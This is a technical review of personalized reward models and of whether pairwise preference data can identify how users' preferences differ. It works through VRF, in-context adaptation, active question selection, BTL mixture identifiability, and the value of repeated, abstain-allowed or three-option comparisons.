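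When each user answers only a few questions, training can favor a model that ignores z. Suppose again that there are two equally common types, and that on every question one picks the first response 70% of the time and the other 30%. A model that ignores the types predicts 50% for every answer. Using the types perfectly raises the expected log-likelihood of a user's answers by only 0.013 if she answers two questions, and by 0.35 if she answers ten. With two answers, the loss from a slightly inaccurate encoder exceeds the gain, so training does better by ignoring z.

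Even without collapse, the encoder may not improve accuracy. Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce VPL's UltraFeedback test, which covers only users seen in training. Their simpler model scored 61.61%, compared with the 61.49% Poddar and colleagues had reported for VPL.

Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorization (VRF), combines an encoder with shared basis rewards.

1. The encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution in a preference space.
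2. VRF multiplies these distributions to get one for the user. Its mean is the average of the individual means, weighted by their precision (one divided by the variance).
3. Each basis reward has its own normal distribution in the same space. The closer it is to the user's distribution, the more weight it gets.
4. The user's reward is the weighted average of the basis rewards.

During training, VRF shrinks a predicted reward gap when the basis rewards give different values for it. It applies the attenuation formula for a population to one person, using the user's weights to compute the variance across the basis rewards. VRF therefore treats a user who firmly values two conflicting criteria as if she applied only one of them and we didn't know which.

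VRF's measure of uncertainty about a user has a similar weakness. Multiplying normal distributions adds their precisions, so the combined variance can reflect how many comparisons a user gave and how vague each one looks by itself, but not whether they contradict each other.

The table gives accuracy on users who were not in the training data.

| Data | Single reward model | VRF |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 90.5% | 95.1% |
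| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per seen user | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% |

PersonalLLM simulates its users from reward model scores, while PRISM records the choices of real people, who had an average of 5.7 conversations each. On PRISM, VRF's gain over the single model is 1.4 percentage points, with standard deviations between runs of 0.5 for VRF and 0.9 for the single model. For TL;DR, Lee and colleagues cite the original dataset, not the version with length-based preferences, and the gain is a small fraction of PAL's. In a test with one to nine comparisons per PRISM user, VRF's lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points.

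VRF's predicted probabilities improved more than its accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. VRF computed a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that optimize them, excluding the time the language model took to process the comparisons. In the same experiments, VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF did worse overall than the single reward model on PersonalLLM, although researchers testing a competing method rarely use its best version.

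### Inferring preferences in context

A transformer can also take a user's comparisons as part of its input and directly predict her next choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies this with a very simple transformer, which has one layer and no nonlinearity in its attention. Given M comparisons, it predicts the reward gap for a new feature difference X as

(1/M) Σ_j X_jᵀ U X,

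where U is a matrix that it learned from other users. The paper proves that this transformer gets some new users' choice probabilities wrong, even with unlimited comparisons.

Even with one feature, a linear rule for inferring weights from average answers can't be right for every user. Suppose the responses in every comparison differ by one unit of the feature, and the user's weight on it is w. Each answer counts as 1 if she picks the response with more of the feature and −1 otherwise. As the number of comparisons grows, her average tends to tanh(w/2), which is 0.46 for w = 1 and 0.96 for w = 4. A linear rule that is right for w = 1 multiplies the average by 2.16, so it estimates a weight of 2.1 for the user whose weight is 4. A user with a weight of 2.1 would pick the response with more of the feature 89% of the time, but this user picks it 98% of the time.

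The proof shows only that the linear rule fails, which does not support the paper's conclusion that adaptation from comparisons alone is "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers. A deeper transformer need not use a linear rule. In the example, we can recover w exactly by taking the log-odds of the user's choices, and logistic regression does the same with several features that vary independently.

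In simulations, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters correctly predicted 92.5% of choices for users like those in training, but only 69.4% for users from a different distribution. Adding response times raised accuracy for the second group to 87.5%, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. For each question, the simulation averaged the response times of several annotators with identical tastes, and a developer would rarely have such data.

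The paper also includes a test on 42 people who chose between pairs of food lotteries. With 16 comparisons as context, accuracy was 67.5% for people similar to those in training and 63.1% for a held-out group. Adding response times raised these to 71.0% and 70.5%. The test had no baseline with a single reward model for everyone, so we can't tell how much adapting to each person helped.

Barreto and colleagues also tested two general-purpose chatbots, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on this task. Given ten comparisons from a synthetic rater, both predicted the rater's other choices no better than chance. Both models date from 2024, and a preference for adverbs is unusually hard to spot by reading, so I do not expect this result to hold for current models and ordinary preferences.

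### Choosing informative questions

We can learn more from the same number of answers if we choose the questions well. PReF picks the pair whose predicted reward gap is most uncertain. With w the current estimate, it computes

H = Σ_j σ′(w · X_j) X_j X_jᵀ + βI,

where β is the strength of the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. The inverse of H approximates the covariance of the remaining uncertainty about the user, so Xᵀ H⁻¹ X is approximately the variance of the reward gap for a feature difference X. PReF looks for the X that makes this largest.

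After three answers from the user in the worked example, the estimate of their weights is most uncertain along the direction (0.41, 0.91), where the variance is 0.65, compared with 0.40 at right angles to it. The next question should therefore offer two responses, one much blunter and somewhat longer than the other. PReF steers the language model to write such a pair. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 such questions are enough to estimate a user's weights.

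This criterion doesn't account for how predictable the answer is. Suppose one pair has a predicted gap of 4 with a variance of 1, and another has a predicted gap of 0 with a variance of 0.5. PReF would select the first, although the user will almost certainly give the expected answer. Multiplying the variance by σ′ of the predicted gap corrects for this and gives 0.018 for the first pair and 0.125 for the second. This correction matters less at the start, when all predicted gaps are small.

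### Users unlike those in training

A new user may care about something that the shared features don't capture. If training users differed only in their tastes for length and bluntness, the model may have no feature for humour, in which case it can't learn that she likes jokes, however many comparisons she makes.

Restrictions on the weights also limit which users a model can represent. PAL can only place users inside the region spanned by its prototypes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and LoRe's averages are limited in the same way. Suppose a model has two basis rewards that are identical except for their weights on bluntness, which are −1 and 2. The model can assign at most 2 to a user whose true weight is 4, and no less than −1 to a user whose true weight is −3. Unrestricted weights can represent both users, but they leave more possibilities to rule out with a few comparisons.

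Unusual users also need more comparisons when the prior reflects the training population. If most training users like long answers, a sensible prior for the length weight might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A new user who prefers short answers could then compare pairs of answers that are similar except for a one-unit difference in length. If she chose the shorter answer seven times in a row, her estimated length weight would still be positive, meaning a preference for long answers. It would reach zero after the eighth choice. With a wider prior, fewer choices would be needed to correct the estimate, but estimates for everyone else would be noisier.

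## What can anonymous comparisons reveal about differences between users?

To fit user-specific reward models, we need comparisons linked to each user, but many datasets contain only anonymous comparisons. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, we could learn only what fraction of the population picks each response in every pair. These fractions determine how users differ only under some assumptions about the users.

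### What identifiability means

The parameters of a BTL mixture are its types' rewards and shares, which together imply a choice probability for each pair of responses. The parameters are identifiable if no others imply the same probabilities, so that unlimited data would determine them uniquely. We don't count differences in how the types are numbered. We also fix each type's reward for one response at zero, because adding a constant to all of a type's rewards doesn't change its choice probabilities.

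A model is generically identifiable if uniqueness fails only on a set of measure zero. A line on a map has measure zero because a point chosen at random from the map has zero probability of landing on it.

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses these definitions and sets aside the practical questions of how many comparisons we need and whether an algorithm can find the answer in a reasonable time. An identifiable model may require more data than anyone will collect, and EM can get stuck at a wrong solution even if the right one is unique. But if two populations imply the same probabilities, we cannot distinguish them with any amount of data or compute.

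### Opposite users cancel out

Suppose half of users have the reward function r and the other half have −r. If the first type's reward gap between A and B is z, the probability that a random user picks A is

½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair and for any z. A population that is bitterly divided about everything therefore produces the same anonymous data as one in which nobody cares about anything.

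Opposites can also hide when one type is more common. If 60% of users have r and 40% have −r, the choice probability is

0.6σ(z) + 0.4(1 − σ(z)) = 0.4 + 0.2σ(z).

Suppose 60% of users have reward function r and 40% have −r. If z is the difference in r between two responses, a random user prefers the first with probability 0.6σ(z) + 0.4σ(−z). A population in which 20% of users have r and 80% are indifferent gives 0.2σ(z) + 0.8 × ½, which is the same number, because one user with r and one with −r average to ½, just as two indifferent users do. The two formulas agree for every z, so comparing more responses wouldn't help tell the populations apart.

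In the personality test of Chidambaram and colleagues, two personalities had opposite preferences, and each made up 30% of users. When users chose between two phrases, these opposites cancelled out and looked the same as if 60% of users were indifferent. EM-DPO's best models predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of the opposite personalities' choices, and 65.1% of the third personality's. Models trained separately on users of known personality reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%. A better clustering algorithm could not have closed the gap for the opposites, because the comparisons contained no information that could tell them apart.

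### Counting equations and unknowns

Exact opposites are a special case, so we might hope to recover the types in most other populations. As a first check, we can compare the number of unknowns with the number of probabilities we observe. With two types and n responses, the unknowns are n − 1 free rewards for each type and one type's share of users, or 2n − 1 in total. Anonymous comparisons supply n(n − 1)/2 probabilities.

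| Responses | Unknowns | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 |

With three or four responses, there are more unknowns than equations, so almost every population belongs to a continuous family of populations with the same choice probabilities. Here are two members of one such family, with rewards rounded to two decimals.

| Population | Share | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
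|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| First | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 70% | 3.28 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Second | 30% | 0 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

In both populations, 69% of users pick A over B, 69% pick B over C, and 74% pick A over C. But in the first population, half of users are indifferent and nobody has the opposite ranking, while in the second, 30% of users rank C first.

The same counting applies to K types, which have Kn − 1 unknowns. There are at least as many probabilities as unknowns only if n is at least 2K + 1, so three types need at least seven responses and four types need at least nine. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for a unique solution, because a system with more equations than unknowns can still have several solutions.

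### Two types and five responses

Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of two BTL types over five or more responses is generically identifiable if we know the choice probability for every pair, even if the types' shares are unknown. People had used these mixtures for years without knowing whether they were identifiable.

The proof starts with exactly five responses. Each type's choice probability is a fraction when written in terms of strengths, so multiplying out the denominators turns the ten equations into polynomial equations. These always have at least two solutions, the true population and the same population with the type labels swapped, so the proof must rule out a third.

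By a result from algebraic geometry, a family of polynomial systems has the same number of solutions, counting complex ones, for almost all parameter values, so the researchers need to check only one population. In the population they choose, 30% of users belong to a type with strengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the rest belong to a type with strengths 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. Using the computer algebra program Magma, they confirm that this population has exactly two solutions.

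The test population must not be an unusual one, because the number of solutions there could differ from the number for most populations. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation (1 − tx)x = 0. It has two solutions, x = 0 and x = 1/t, for every t except zero. As t approaches zero, the second solution grows without bound, so checking only t = 0 would wrongly suggest that one solution is normal. Magma can compute a set of polynomials whose zeros include all such misleading parameter values, and the chosen population isn't among those zeros.

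Comparisons among the first five responses determine the types' shares and those responses' rewards. When a sixth response is added, only its strength for each of the two types is unknown. Its comparisons with the first five reduce to linear equations in these two strengths, which have a unique solution except on a set of parameter values of measure zero. The same argument applies to a seventh response and any after it.

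The exceptions to this theorem include some populations that developers care about. One is a population in which all users are alike, which a developer would want to know. The two fitted types are then duplicates with meaningless shares. Populations with shares of exactly 50% also form a set of measure zero, so the theorem by itself guarantees nothing about them. For known shares, Zhang and colleagues work out the case of 70% and 30% and note that the same procedure can check other shares.

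The paper leaves open the case of three or more types. Its method applies in principle, but the computer algebra becomes harder as the system of equations grows. Earlier researchers had handled more than two types by using full rankings, which contain several linked choices from each user.

### A single pair without the BTL formula

The theorem depends on each type following the BTL formula exactly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study a single pair of responses and let each user behave in any way at all. On each occasion, a user prefers A, prefers B, or has no preference. If the interface forces a choice, users with no preference toss a fair coin. Counting an answer of A as 1 and an answer of B as −1, Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities:

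- μ, the mean preference, is the average answer in the population.
- α, the amount of non-preference, is the probability that a random user has no preference on a given occasion.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance across users of each user's own average answer.

Anonymous forced choices determine μ and leave the other two free within a region:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If a user has no preference a fraction a of the time, her average answer lies between −(1 − a) and 1 − a, so its square is at most 1 − a. Averaging over users gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α and an average square of at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from the average square gives τ. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that every point in the region corresponds to some population, so the limits can't be tightened without further assumptions.

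On the pair where 70% of users pick A, the mean preference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so non-preference can be anything up to 0.6 and persistent disagreement can be anything up to 0.84 − α. Three corners of the region these limits define correspond to the inconsistent, firmly divided and forced-answer populations described earlier.

| Non-preference α | Persistent disagreement τ | Population |
|---|---|---|
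| 0 | 0 | Every user picks A 70% of the time |
| 0 | 0.84 | 70% of users always pick A and 30% always pick B |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 40% of users always prefer A and 60% never have a preference |
| 0.6 | 0 | Every user prefers A 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference |

If α is 0.2, persistent disagreement can still be anywhere between 0 and 0.64. A larger majority narrows the region. When 95% of users pick A, μ is 0.9, so α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19.

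A developer might average out the noise in the table's first population, personalize for the second, and let users abstain in the last two. But if two populations have the same μ, any test that uses anonymous answers to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

It is generous to assume that undecided users choose by coin toss. If they tend to click on the left response, even μ partly measures this habit. Saravanan and colleagues test their theory only on synthetic populations built from the proofs, so we don't know which part of the region real users occupy.

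### From one pair to several

If users have stable preferences, comparing several responses narrows down how those preferences could be distributed, even without the BTL formula. In *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons*, Tatli, Chen and Vinayak ask how much of the population lies in each region of a preference space, since one comparison per person cannot determine anyone's individual preferences. Suppose that each user has an ideal answer length and always picks the closer of two answers. If the answers have lengths 1, 2 and 3, the fraction of users who pick 1 over 2 is the fraction with ideals below 1.5, and the fraction who pick 3 over 2 is the fraction with ideals above 2.5. The remaining users have ideals between 1.5 and 2.5, so we learn the sizes of three groups, but not how ideals vary within each group.

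With two features, three responses generally divide users into six regions, one for each possible ranking, and three probabilities can't determine six shares. Suppose 70% of users prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C. Then the share of users who rank them A, B, C must be 40 percentage points larger than the share who rank them C, B, A. The first share can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and the second anywhere from 0 to 30%. Sher, Fox and colleagues use linear programming to compute such bounds in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*. They find that when the model doesn't describe products by their features, choices from varying sets of products do not fully determine the distribution of rankings.

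### Arbitrary distributions of weights

Chidambaram and colleagues study the random-coefficients model with rewards that are linear in known features. Users choose by the BTL formula, and their weight vectors θ can have any distribution. They prove that this distribution is not identifiable from one binary comparison per user, even with an unlimited number of users.

The proof uses opposite preferences that cancel out. If half of users have weights θ and the other half have −θ, every choice probability is 50%, whatever θ is. This counterexample disproves identifiability, but it doesn't show how many other distributions have the same problem. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim than the proof supports, describing binary comparisons as insufficient with "finite user data". The proof covers only one answer per user. Two answers from each user to the same question would distinguish users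 with strong opposite preferences from indifferent users.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, prove a positive result for users who pick their favourite of three or more options. The distribution of weights is then identifiable, without any assumption about its shape, under three conditions:

- The options' features vary continuously, at least over a small range around zero.
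- Users' weights are independent of the features of the options they see.
- The distribution's moments don't grow too fast (the Carleman condition).

Normal distributions satisfy the third condition. Lognormal distributions don't, because different distributions can share all of a lognormal's moments.

The working-paper version, Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, explains why two options fall short. The logistic function has the expansion

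σ(z) = ½ + z/4 − z³/48 + z⁵/480 − …

with no even powers after the constant. If X is the feature difference between two responses, the population choice probability near X = 0 is

P(X) = ½ + E[θ · X]/4 − E[(θ · X)³]/48 + …

The derivatives of P at zero give the means of the weights, their third moments, their fifth moments and so on. The variances and all other even moments drop out. With three options, two of which have identical features, the probability of picking the third is the average of e^z/(2 + e^z), where z = θ · X and X is now the difference between the third option and the other two. This equals

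1/3 + (2/9)E[θ · X] + (1/27)E[(θ · X)²] + …,

so the second moments appear as well. Bajari and colleagues show that no later term vanishes either.

If g is the density of users' weights θ, the choice probabilities in binary comparisons depend only on the difference g(θ) − g(−θ), because equal numbers of users with opposite weights cancel out. This is why extra assumptions about g sometimes help identify it.

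If there is one feature and users' preferences for it follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the third moment is m³ + 3ms². The comparisons determine m and this third moment, which together determine s unless m is zero. If m is zero, every choice probability is 50% regardless of s.

If every user puts a positive weight on the same feature, such as accuracy, no two users can have exactly opposite preferences. Wherever g(θ) is positive, g(−θ) is zero, so g(θ) − g(−θ) equals g(θ). In that case, binary comparisons identify the whole distribution if features vary continuously and the distribution's tails are not too heavy. Bajari and colleagues report that Ichimura and Thompson had earlier used this kind of restriction without assuming logistic choices, but needed features that vary over an unlimited range.

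**Independent weights.** Bajari and colleagues also claim that binary choices suffice if users' weights on different features are independent. For two features, they recover the second moment of θ₂ by dividing E[θ₁θ₂²] by E[θ₁], which fails when E[θ₁] is zero. The claim needs a further condition, because if the two weights are independent and symmetric around zero, users again pick each response half the time however much the weights vary.

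The means of the weights are odd moments, so they are identifiable under these assumptions. However, Shirali and colleagues showed that anonymous comparisons do not in general determine the average reward.

### Why the results don't conflict

The positive and negative theorems make different assumptions about preferences and data.

| Result | Preferences | Choices | What is identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
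| Saravanan and colleagues | Any | One pair | Mean preference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two BTL types | All pairs among five or more responses | Types and shares, generically |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | BTL with any distribution of linear weights | Pairs | Not the whole distribution |
| Bajari and colleagues | BTL with any distribution of linear weights | Pairs with continuously varying features | Odd moments |
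| Fox and colleagues | Logit with any distribution of linear weights, subject to the Carleman condition | Best of three or more options with continuously varying features | The whole distribution |

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows exceptions, so it is compatible with the theorem of Chidambaram and colleagues, which a single exception is enough to prove. Binary comparisons rarely fail to identify the distribution of preferences when there are two types, because two types are almost never exact opposites. Failure is common for continuous distributions, which usually contain many opposites. In a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, for example, some users have weights near 1.5 and others have weights near −1.5. We could replace equal numbers of each with users whose weights are near 3 and −3, and no binary choice probability would change.

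The positive results for binary comparisons also depend on the logistic formula. Suppose half of users put a weight of 0.5 on length and the other half put a weight of 4. The probability of picking an answer that is longer by X is then ½σ(0.5X) + ½σ(4X). This curve rises from 0 to 1 and is symmetric around X = 0, so identical users with a different noise distribution could produce the same curve. We can attribute its shape to two types of user only if we assume Gumbel noise. If that assumption is wrong, a BTL mixture fitted to anonymous comparisons can include types that don't exist.

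### Comparisons that nobody repeats

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires many judgments of the same few items, which typical reward-model data don't provide. Most prompts have only two responses, and often a single annotator judges the pair. If every response has its own free reward, N prompts give N probabilities, but a model with two types of user has 2N unknown reward gaps, plus the unknown share of users who belong to the first type. Each additional prompt adds one probability and two unknowns. A single judgment also gives very little information about each probability.

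When rewards are linear in d features shared across prompts, two types have 2d + 1 unknowns no matter how many prompts there are, so each new pair can add an equation without adding an unknown. For this to work, the features have to vary enough. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) shows that, for a single type, the weights are identifiable only if the feature differences span all d dimensions. For example, if the blunter response in a pair is always shorter in proportion to how much blunter it is, we can't tell a preference for bluntness from a preference for short answers.

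Given enough variation, linear features are surprisingly powerful. With one feature and K types, the choice probability satisfies

P(X) − ½ = ½ Σ_k η_k tanh(θ_k X/2).

None of these tanh curves is a weighted sum of others with different steepness. So if X varies continuously, P(X) is enough to identify the types, provided that there are finitely many, no two are exact opposites and none is indifferent. The same argument works for several features if we consider pairs that differ along a single direction. This helps explain how a mixture trained on unlabelled comparisons can separate criteria such as factual accuracy and creativity.

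However, this assumes that the features are known and that rewards are linear in them, whereas a neural reward model learns its own features. As we saw, a single reward function without such restrictions can fit even a deeply divided population when each prompt has only two responses, so any evidence for types comes from the restrictions we place on the reward function. If those restrictions are wrong, the fitted types may only be compensating for the misfit. The variation also has to be independent of users' tastes, which is doubtful when users write their own prompts.

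### Near failures

Generic identifiability excludes exact opposites, but a population close to an exception can be almost as hard to learn. Suppose 51% of users have a reward gap of 3 in favour of A and 49% have a gap of −3. Then 50.9% of users pick A. If the gaps were 1 and −1 instead, 50.5% would pick A. To separate these two figures by two standard errors, we would need about 51,000 judgments of this pair, even if we already knew each group's share. With shares of 50.1% and 49.9%, we would need about 5.1 million.

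The same difficulty arises even when no users have opposite preferences. Bajari and colleagues warn that estimating a distribution can be ill-posed even when the distribution is identifiable, so small errors in the choice probabilities can cause large errors in the estimated distribution. For example, everyone in one population might have a weight of 1 on length, while in another population half have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 1.5. The table shows how often users pick the longer answer, and how many judgments we would need to separate the two populations by two standard errors if we knew that the average weight was 1.

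| Difference in length | Everyone alike | Two types | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.2% | 280 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.0% | 6,500 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 300,000 |

For small differences in length, the gap between the two populations shrinks with the cube of the difference, so halving the difference multiplies the number of judgments needed to tell them apart by about 64. Arbitrarily similar responses are enough to identify the types in theory, but in practice nearly all the information comes from pairs that differ a lot. For those pairs, the estimates depend most on whether rewards are linear and choices logistic.

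## Which further data identify the differences, and what stays ambiguous?

Anonymous comparisons are not enough to identify how users' preferences differ, mainly because they do not show which answers came from the same user. Most of the data that would help connect two or more judgments to the same user. The simplest way to collect such data is to ask each user the same question more than once.

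### Asking the same question twice

Count an answer of A as 1 and an answer of B as −1, and let m(u) be user u's average answer to one particular pair. The product of two answers is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so they differ with probability (1 − average product)/2. If both answers come from user u and are independent, their average product is m(u)². If they come from two random users, it is μ², where μ is the average of m(u) over the population. Therefore

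disagreement between users − disagreement within users = (1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − E[m(u)²])/2 = (E[m(u)²] − μ²)/2 = τ/2,

where τ is the persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove this identity without using the BTL formula.

Suppose two equally common types have average answers of 0.8 and −0.8, so one picks A 90% of the time and the other 10%. Two random users disagree 50% of the time, while a single user contradicts herself 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. τ is twice the difference, 2 × (0.50 − 0.18) = 0.64. If everyone tossed a coin instead, both rates would be 50% and τ would be zero, although the anonymous answers would look the same.

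Two answers per user identify the variance of m(u) but not its whole distribution. Suppose 32% of users always pick A, 32% always pick B, and 36% have no preference and toss a coin. As with the two types, two random users disagree 50% of the time, and one user's two answers differ 18% of the time. Three answers per user would not distinguish this population from the two types either, but four would, because 69% of users would give the same answer all four times, compared with 66% in the two-type population.

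Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement can also come from stable differences other than values, such as two groups of annotators reading the instructions differently.

### If users remember their first answer

The identity assumes that a user's two answers are independent once we know who she is, and memory violates this. Suppose that she recalls and repeats her first answer with probability ρ, and otherwise judges the pair afresh. The average product becomes ρ + (1 − ρ)E[m(u)²], so the measured persistent disagreement is

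τ + ρ(1 − E[m(u)²]).

With ρ = 0.3, the two types above would give 0.75 instead of 0.64, and a population of users who choose by coin toss would give 0.3 instead of zero. Memory therefore distorts the result most when users are inconsistent, which is when a developer most needs to know whether their disagreement reflects different preferences.

Tiredness has the opposite effect. If users answer the second question at random a quarter of the time, the covariance between their answers falls by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48 for the two types. Randomizing the order of the responses each time turns a habit of clicking the left one into noise.

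Saravanan and colleagues assume independence but don't test it on real annotators. A developer could partially test it by asking an annotator the same question three times, for example at the start, after ten minutes, and after a week. If answers are independent and tastes are stable, the first answer will agree with the second as often as with the third. If it agrees less often with the third, the cause could be either memory or a change of taste. The test would miss memory effects that last longer than a week.

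### Letting users abstain

If users can decline to choose, the share who decline gives the non-preference α, and the share picking A minus the share picking B gives μ. For example, if 60% pick A, 20% pick B and 20% abstain, then α is 0.2 and μ is 0.4. If the abstainers had to choose by tossing a coin, 70% of answers would be for A.

Abstention data don't show which answers came from the same user, so persistent disagreement could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.64. Repeated questions can't distinguish the population with two types from the one in which 36% have no preference. An abstention button would distinguish them if the two types always have a preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both kinds of data to determine all three quantities.

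This reading of α assumes that people abstain only when they have no preference. But a user may also press the button because she can't judge the responses, or to save time on a long comparison. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge" would remove some of this ambiguity. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the BTL model to include ties, which it describes as frequent in preference data.

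### How many answers are enough?

Saravanan and colleagues consider a developer who must decide how to handle disagreement on a question. If α is above its threshold, the developer asks for more information. If α is below its threshold but τ is above its own, the developer personalizes. Otherwise, the developer treats the disagreement as noise. The table gives the number of answers that suffice to make the right choice on one question with 95% probability, if α and τ are each at least 0.1 from their thresholds.

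| Data | Proven to suffice | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 61,280 | about 700 |
| Repeat pairs | 15,320 | about 700 |
| Answers with abstention allowed | 958 | about 100 |

The proven figures are worst-case bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every population but is usually loose. The last column uses the standard large-sample approximation to get each estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence, so it is more useful for planning but is not guaranteed.

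A simulation by Saravanan and colleagues also suggests that far fewer answers can be useful. They gave their decision rule 512 single answers per question and at most 64 each of the other two kinds. The rule reliably chose the right action when it had all three kinds of data, but it did little better than chance with single answers alone, because the simulated questions all had matching shares of answers.

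A typical preference dataset has only one or two annotators per prompt, so collecting even 700 repeat pairs per question would be impractical. But we can estimate the average persistent disagreement over many questions with only three answers to each. One user answers twice, giving y₁ and y₂, and another answers once, giving y₃. Then y₁y₂ − y₁y₃ has mean τ for that question. If different users answer different questions, averaging over 1,000 questions gives a standard error of at most 0.045. So 3,000 answers would be enough to tell whether a dataset contains much persistent disagreement, but not which questions it occurs on.

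### Choosing from three responses

When a user chooses one of three responses, that single choice shows how the same user compares it with each of the other two. Suppose that half of users have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for responses A, B and C, and the other half have the opposite rewards.

| Question | Choice | Opposite types | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair | Either response | 50% | 50% |
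| Best of three | A | 44% | 33% |
| Best of three | B | 12% | 33% |
| Best of three | C | 44% | 33% |

Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these populations, but asking users to choose the best of three items easily does. A user picks B only if they prefer it to both A and C, and each type of user strongly prefers one of those to B. Pairwise answers show how often users prefer B to A and how often they prefer B to C, but not how often the same user prefers B to both.

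Choices from three and pairwise choices together give the probability of every full ranking. Whenever B beats C, either B is the best of the three or A is above it, so

P(A, then B, then C) = P(B over C) − P(B is best of three).

In the example this is 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38, compared with 0.17 if everyone is indifferent.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF using the theorem of Fox, Kim and colleagues. Under the conditions described earlier, if each user chooses once from three responses, these choices identify the whole distribution of linear reward weights.

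The personality test of EM-DPO fits the theory. Adding a third option to each comparison raised EM-DPO's accuracy for the two opposite personalities by 6.9 and 3.4 percentage points, to 58.4% for both. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points for the third personality, which had no opposite. The third option also raised the K-means baseline's average accuracy by 1.3 points, so some of the improvement may come from each answer containing more information.

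Zhang and colleagues prove that mixtures of two user types are generically identifiable from choices among three items, or from full Plackett-Luce rankings, when there are at least four items in total. Pairwise comparisons required five items. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), rankings of m items fail to identify some mixtures of K types whenever K is at least (m + 1)/2, so identifying every mixture of three types requires rankings of at least six items.

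### Correlated rewards

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for a model in which the items' utilities have a joint normal distribution. A positive correlation between two items means that people who like one tend to like the other. With three or more items, pairwise comparisons never determine these correlations, but choices from sets of three do.

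The proof for three items uses the gaps between their utilities. The probability that A beats B determines the mean of the gap between their utilities divided by its standard deviation. The probability that A beats B while B beats C then determines how the two gaps are correlated. Together, these probabilities determine the distribution of the gaps up to a common scale. With more items, overlapping triples make the scales consistent across triples.

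Ignoring logarithms, the number of rankings needed for a maximum error of ε grows like n²/ε², which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show is close to the best possible. However, their bound also contains a factor of γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three items. Since three items have six rankings, γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10^18, which makes the bound too large to use for deciding how much data to collect.

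The model was tested on predicting a user's choice between two items from her ranking of four others. In a synthetic population with equal average utilities and strong correlations, it was 79% accurate when fitted on choices from three items and 50% accurate when fitted on pairs. On real data about films, jokes and sushi, fitting on choices from three beat fitting on pairs by one to five percentage points. But the model fitted on choices from three beat a plain logit model, which ignores the user's ranking, on only one dataset, and by two points. In that dataset, which was about sushi, every user had ranked every item. Better identification therefore didn't improve predictions much on the real data.

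A choice from three options also links judgments that a user makes at one sitting. With only one choice per user, the data can't distinguish one person who wants short answers today and long ones tomorrow from two people with opposite tastes. The theorem for logit models attributes all variation beyond independent Gumbel noise to differences between users. Finding out whether those differences last still requires asking the same people again later.

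### How many comparisons per user?

With panel data, the answer depends on whether we want to know each user's weights or only how weights vary across the population.

For one user with weights θ, the BTL formula gives

θ · X = log(p / (1 − p)),

where X is the feature difference and p is her probability of choosing the first response. With d features, d pairs with linearly independent feature differences give d equations, which determine θ. Chidambaram and colleagues state this result and conclude that the number of comparisons per user has to grow with the number of features. Even that is optimistic, because the equations use exact choice probabilities and a single answer gives only a rough indication of p.

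The distribution of weights is much easier to identify. One comparison per user reveals only its odd moments. If we write s(z) for σ(z) − ½, two comparisons by the same user also give

E[s(θ · X₁) s(θ · X₂)] = E[(θ · X₁)(θ · X₂)]/16 − …,

in which every term has an even degree. By varying X₁ and X₂ near zero, we can recover all the even moments. Two linked comparisons per user therefore identify the whole distribution under the same conditions as one choice from three, as long as tastes are stable and the noise in the two answers is independent. The subtitle of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper is "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", but three options are necessary only if each user answers once.

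This result depends on the logistic formula and continuously varying features. The tensor methods for user types require neither, but they need at least three comparisons per user and linearly independent types.

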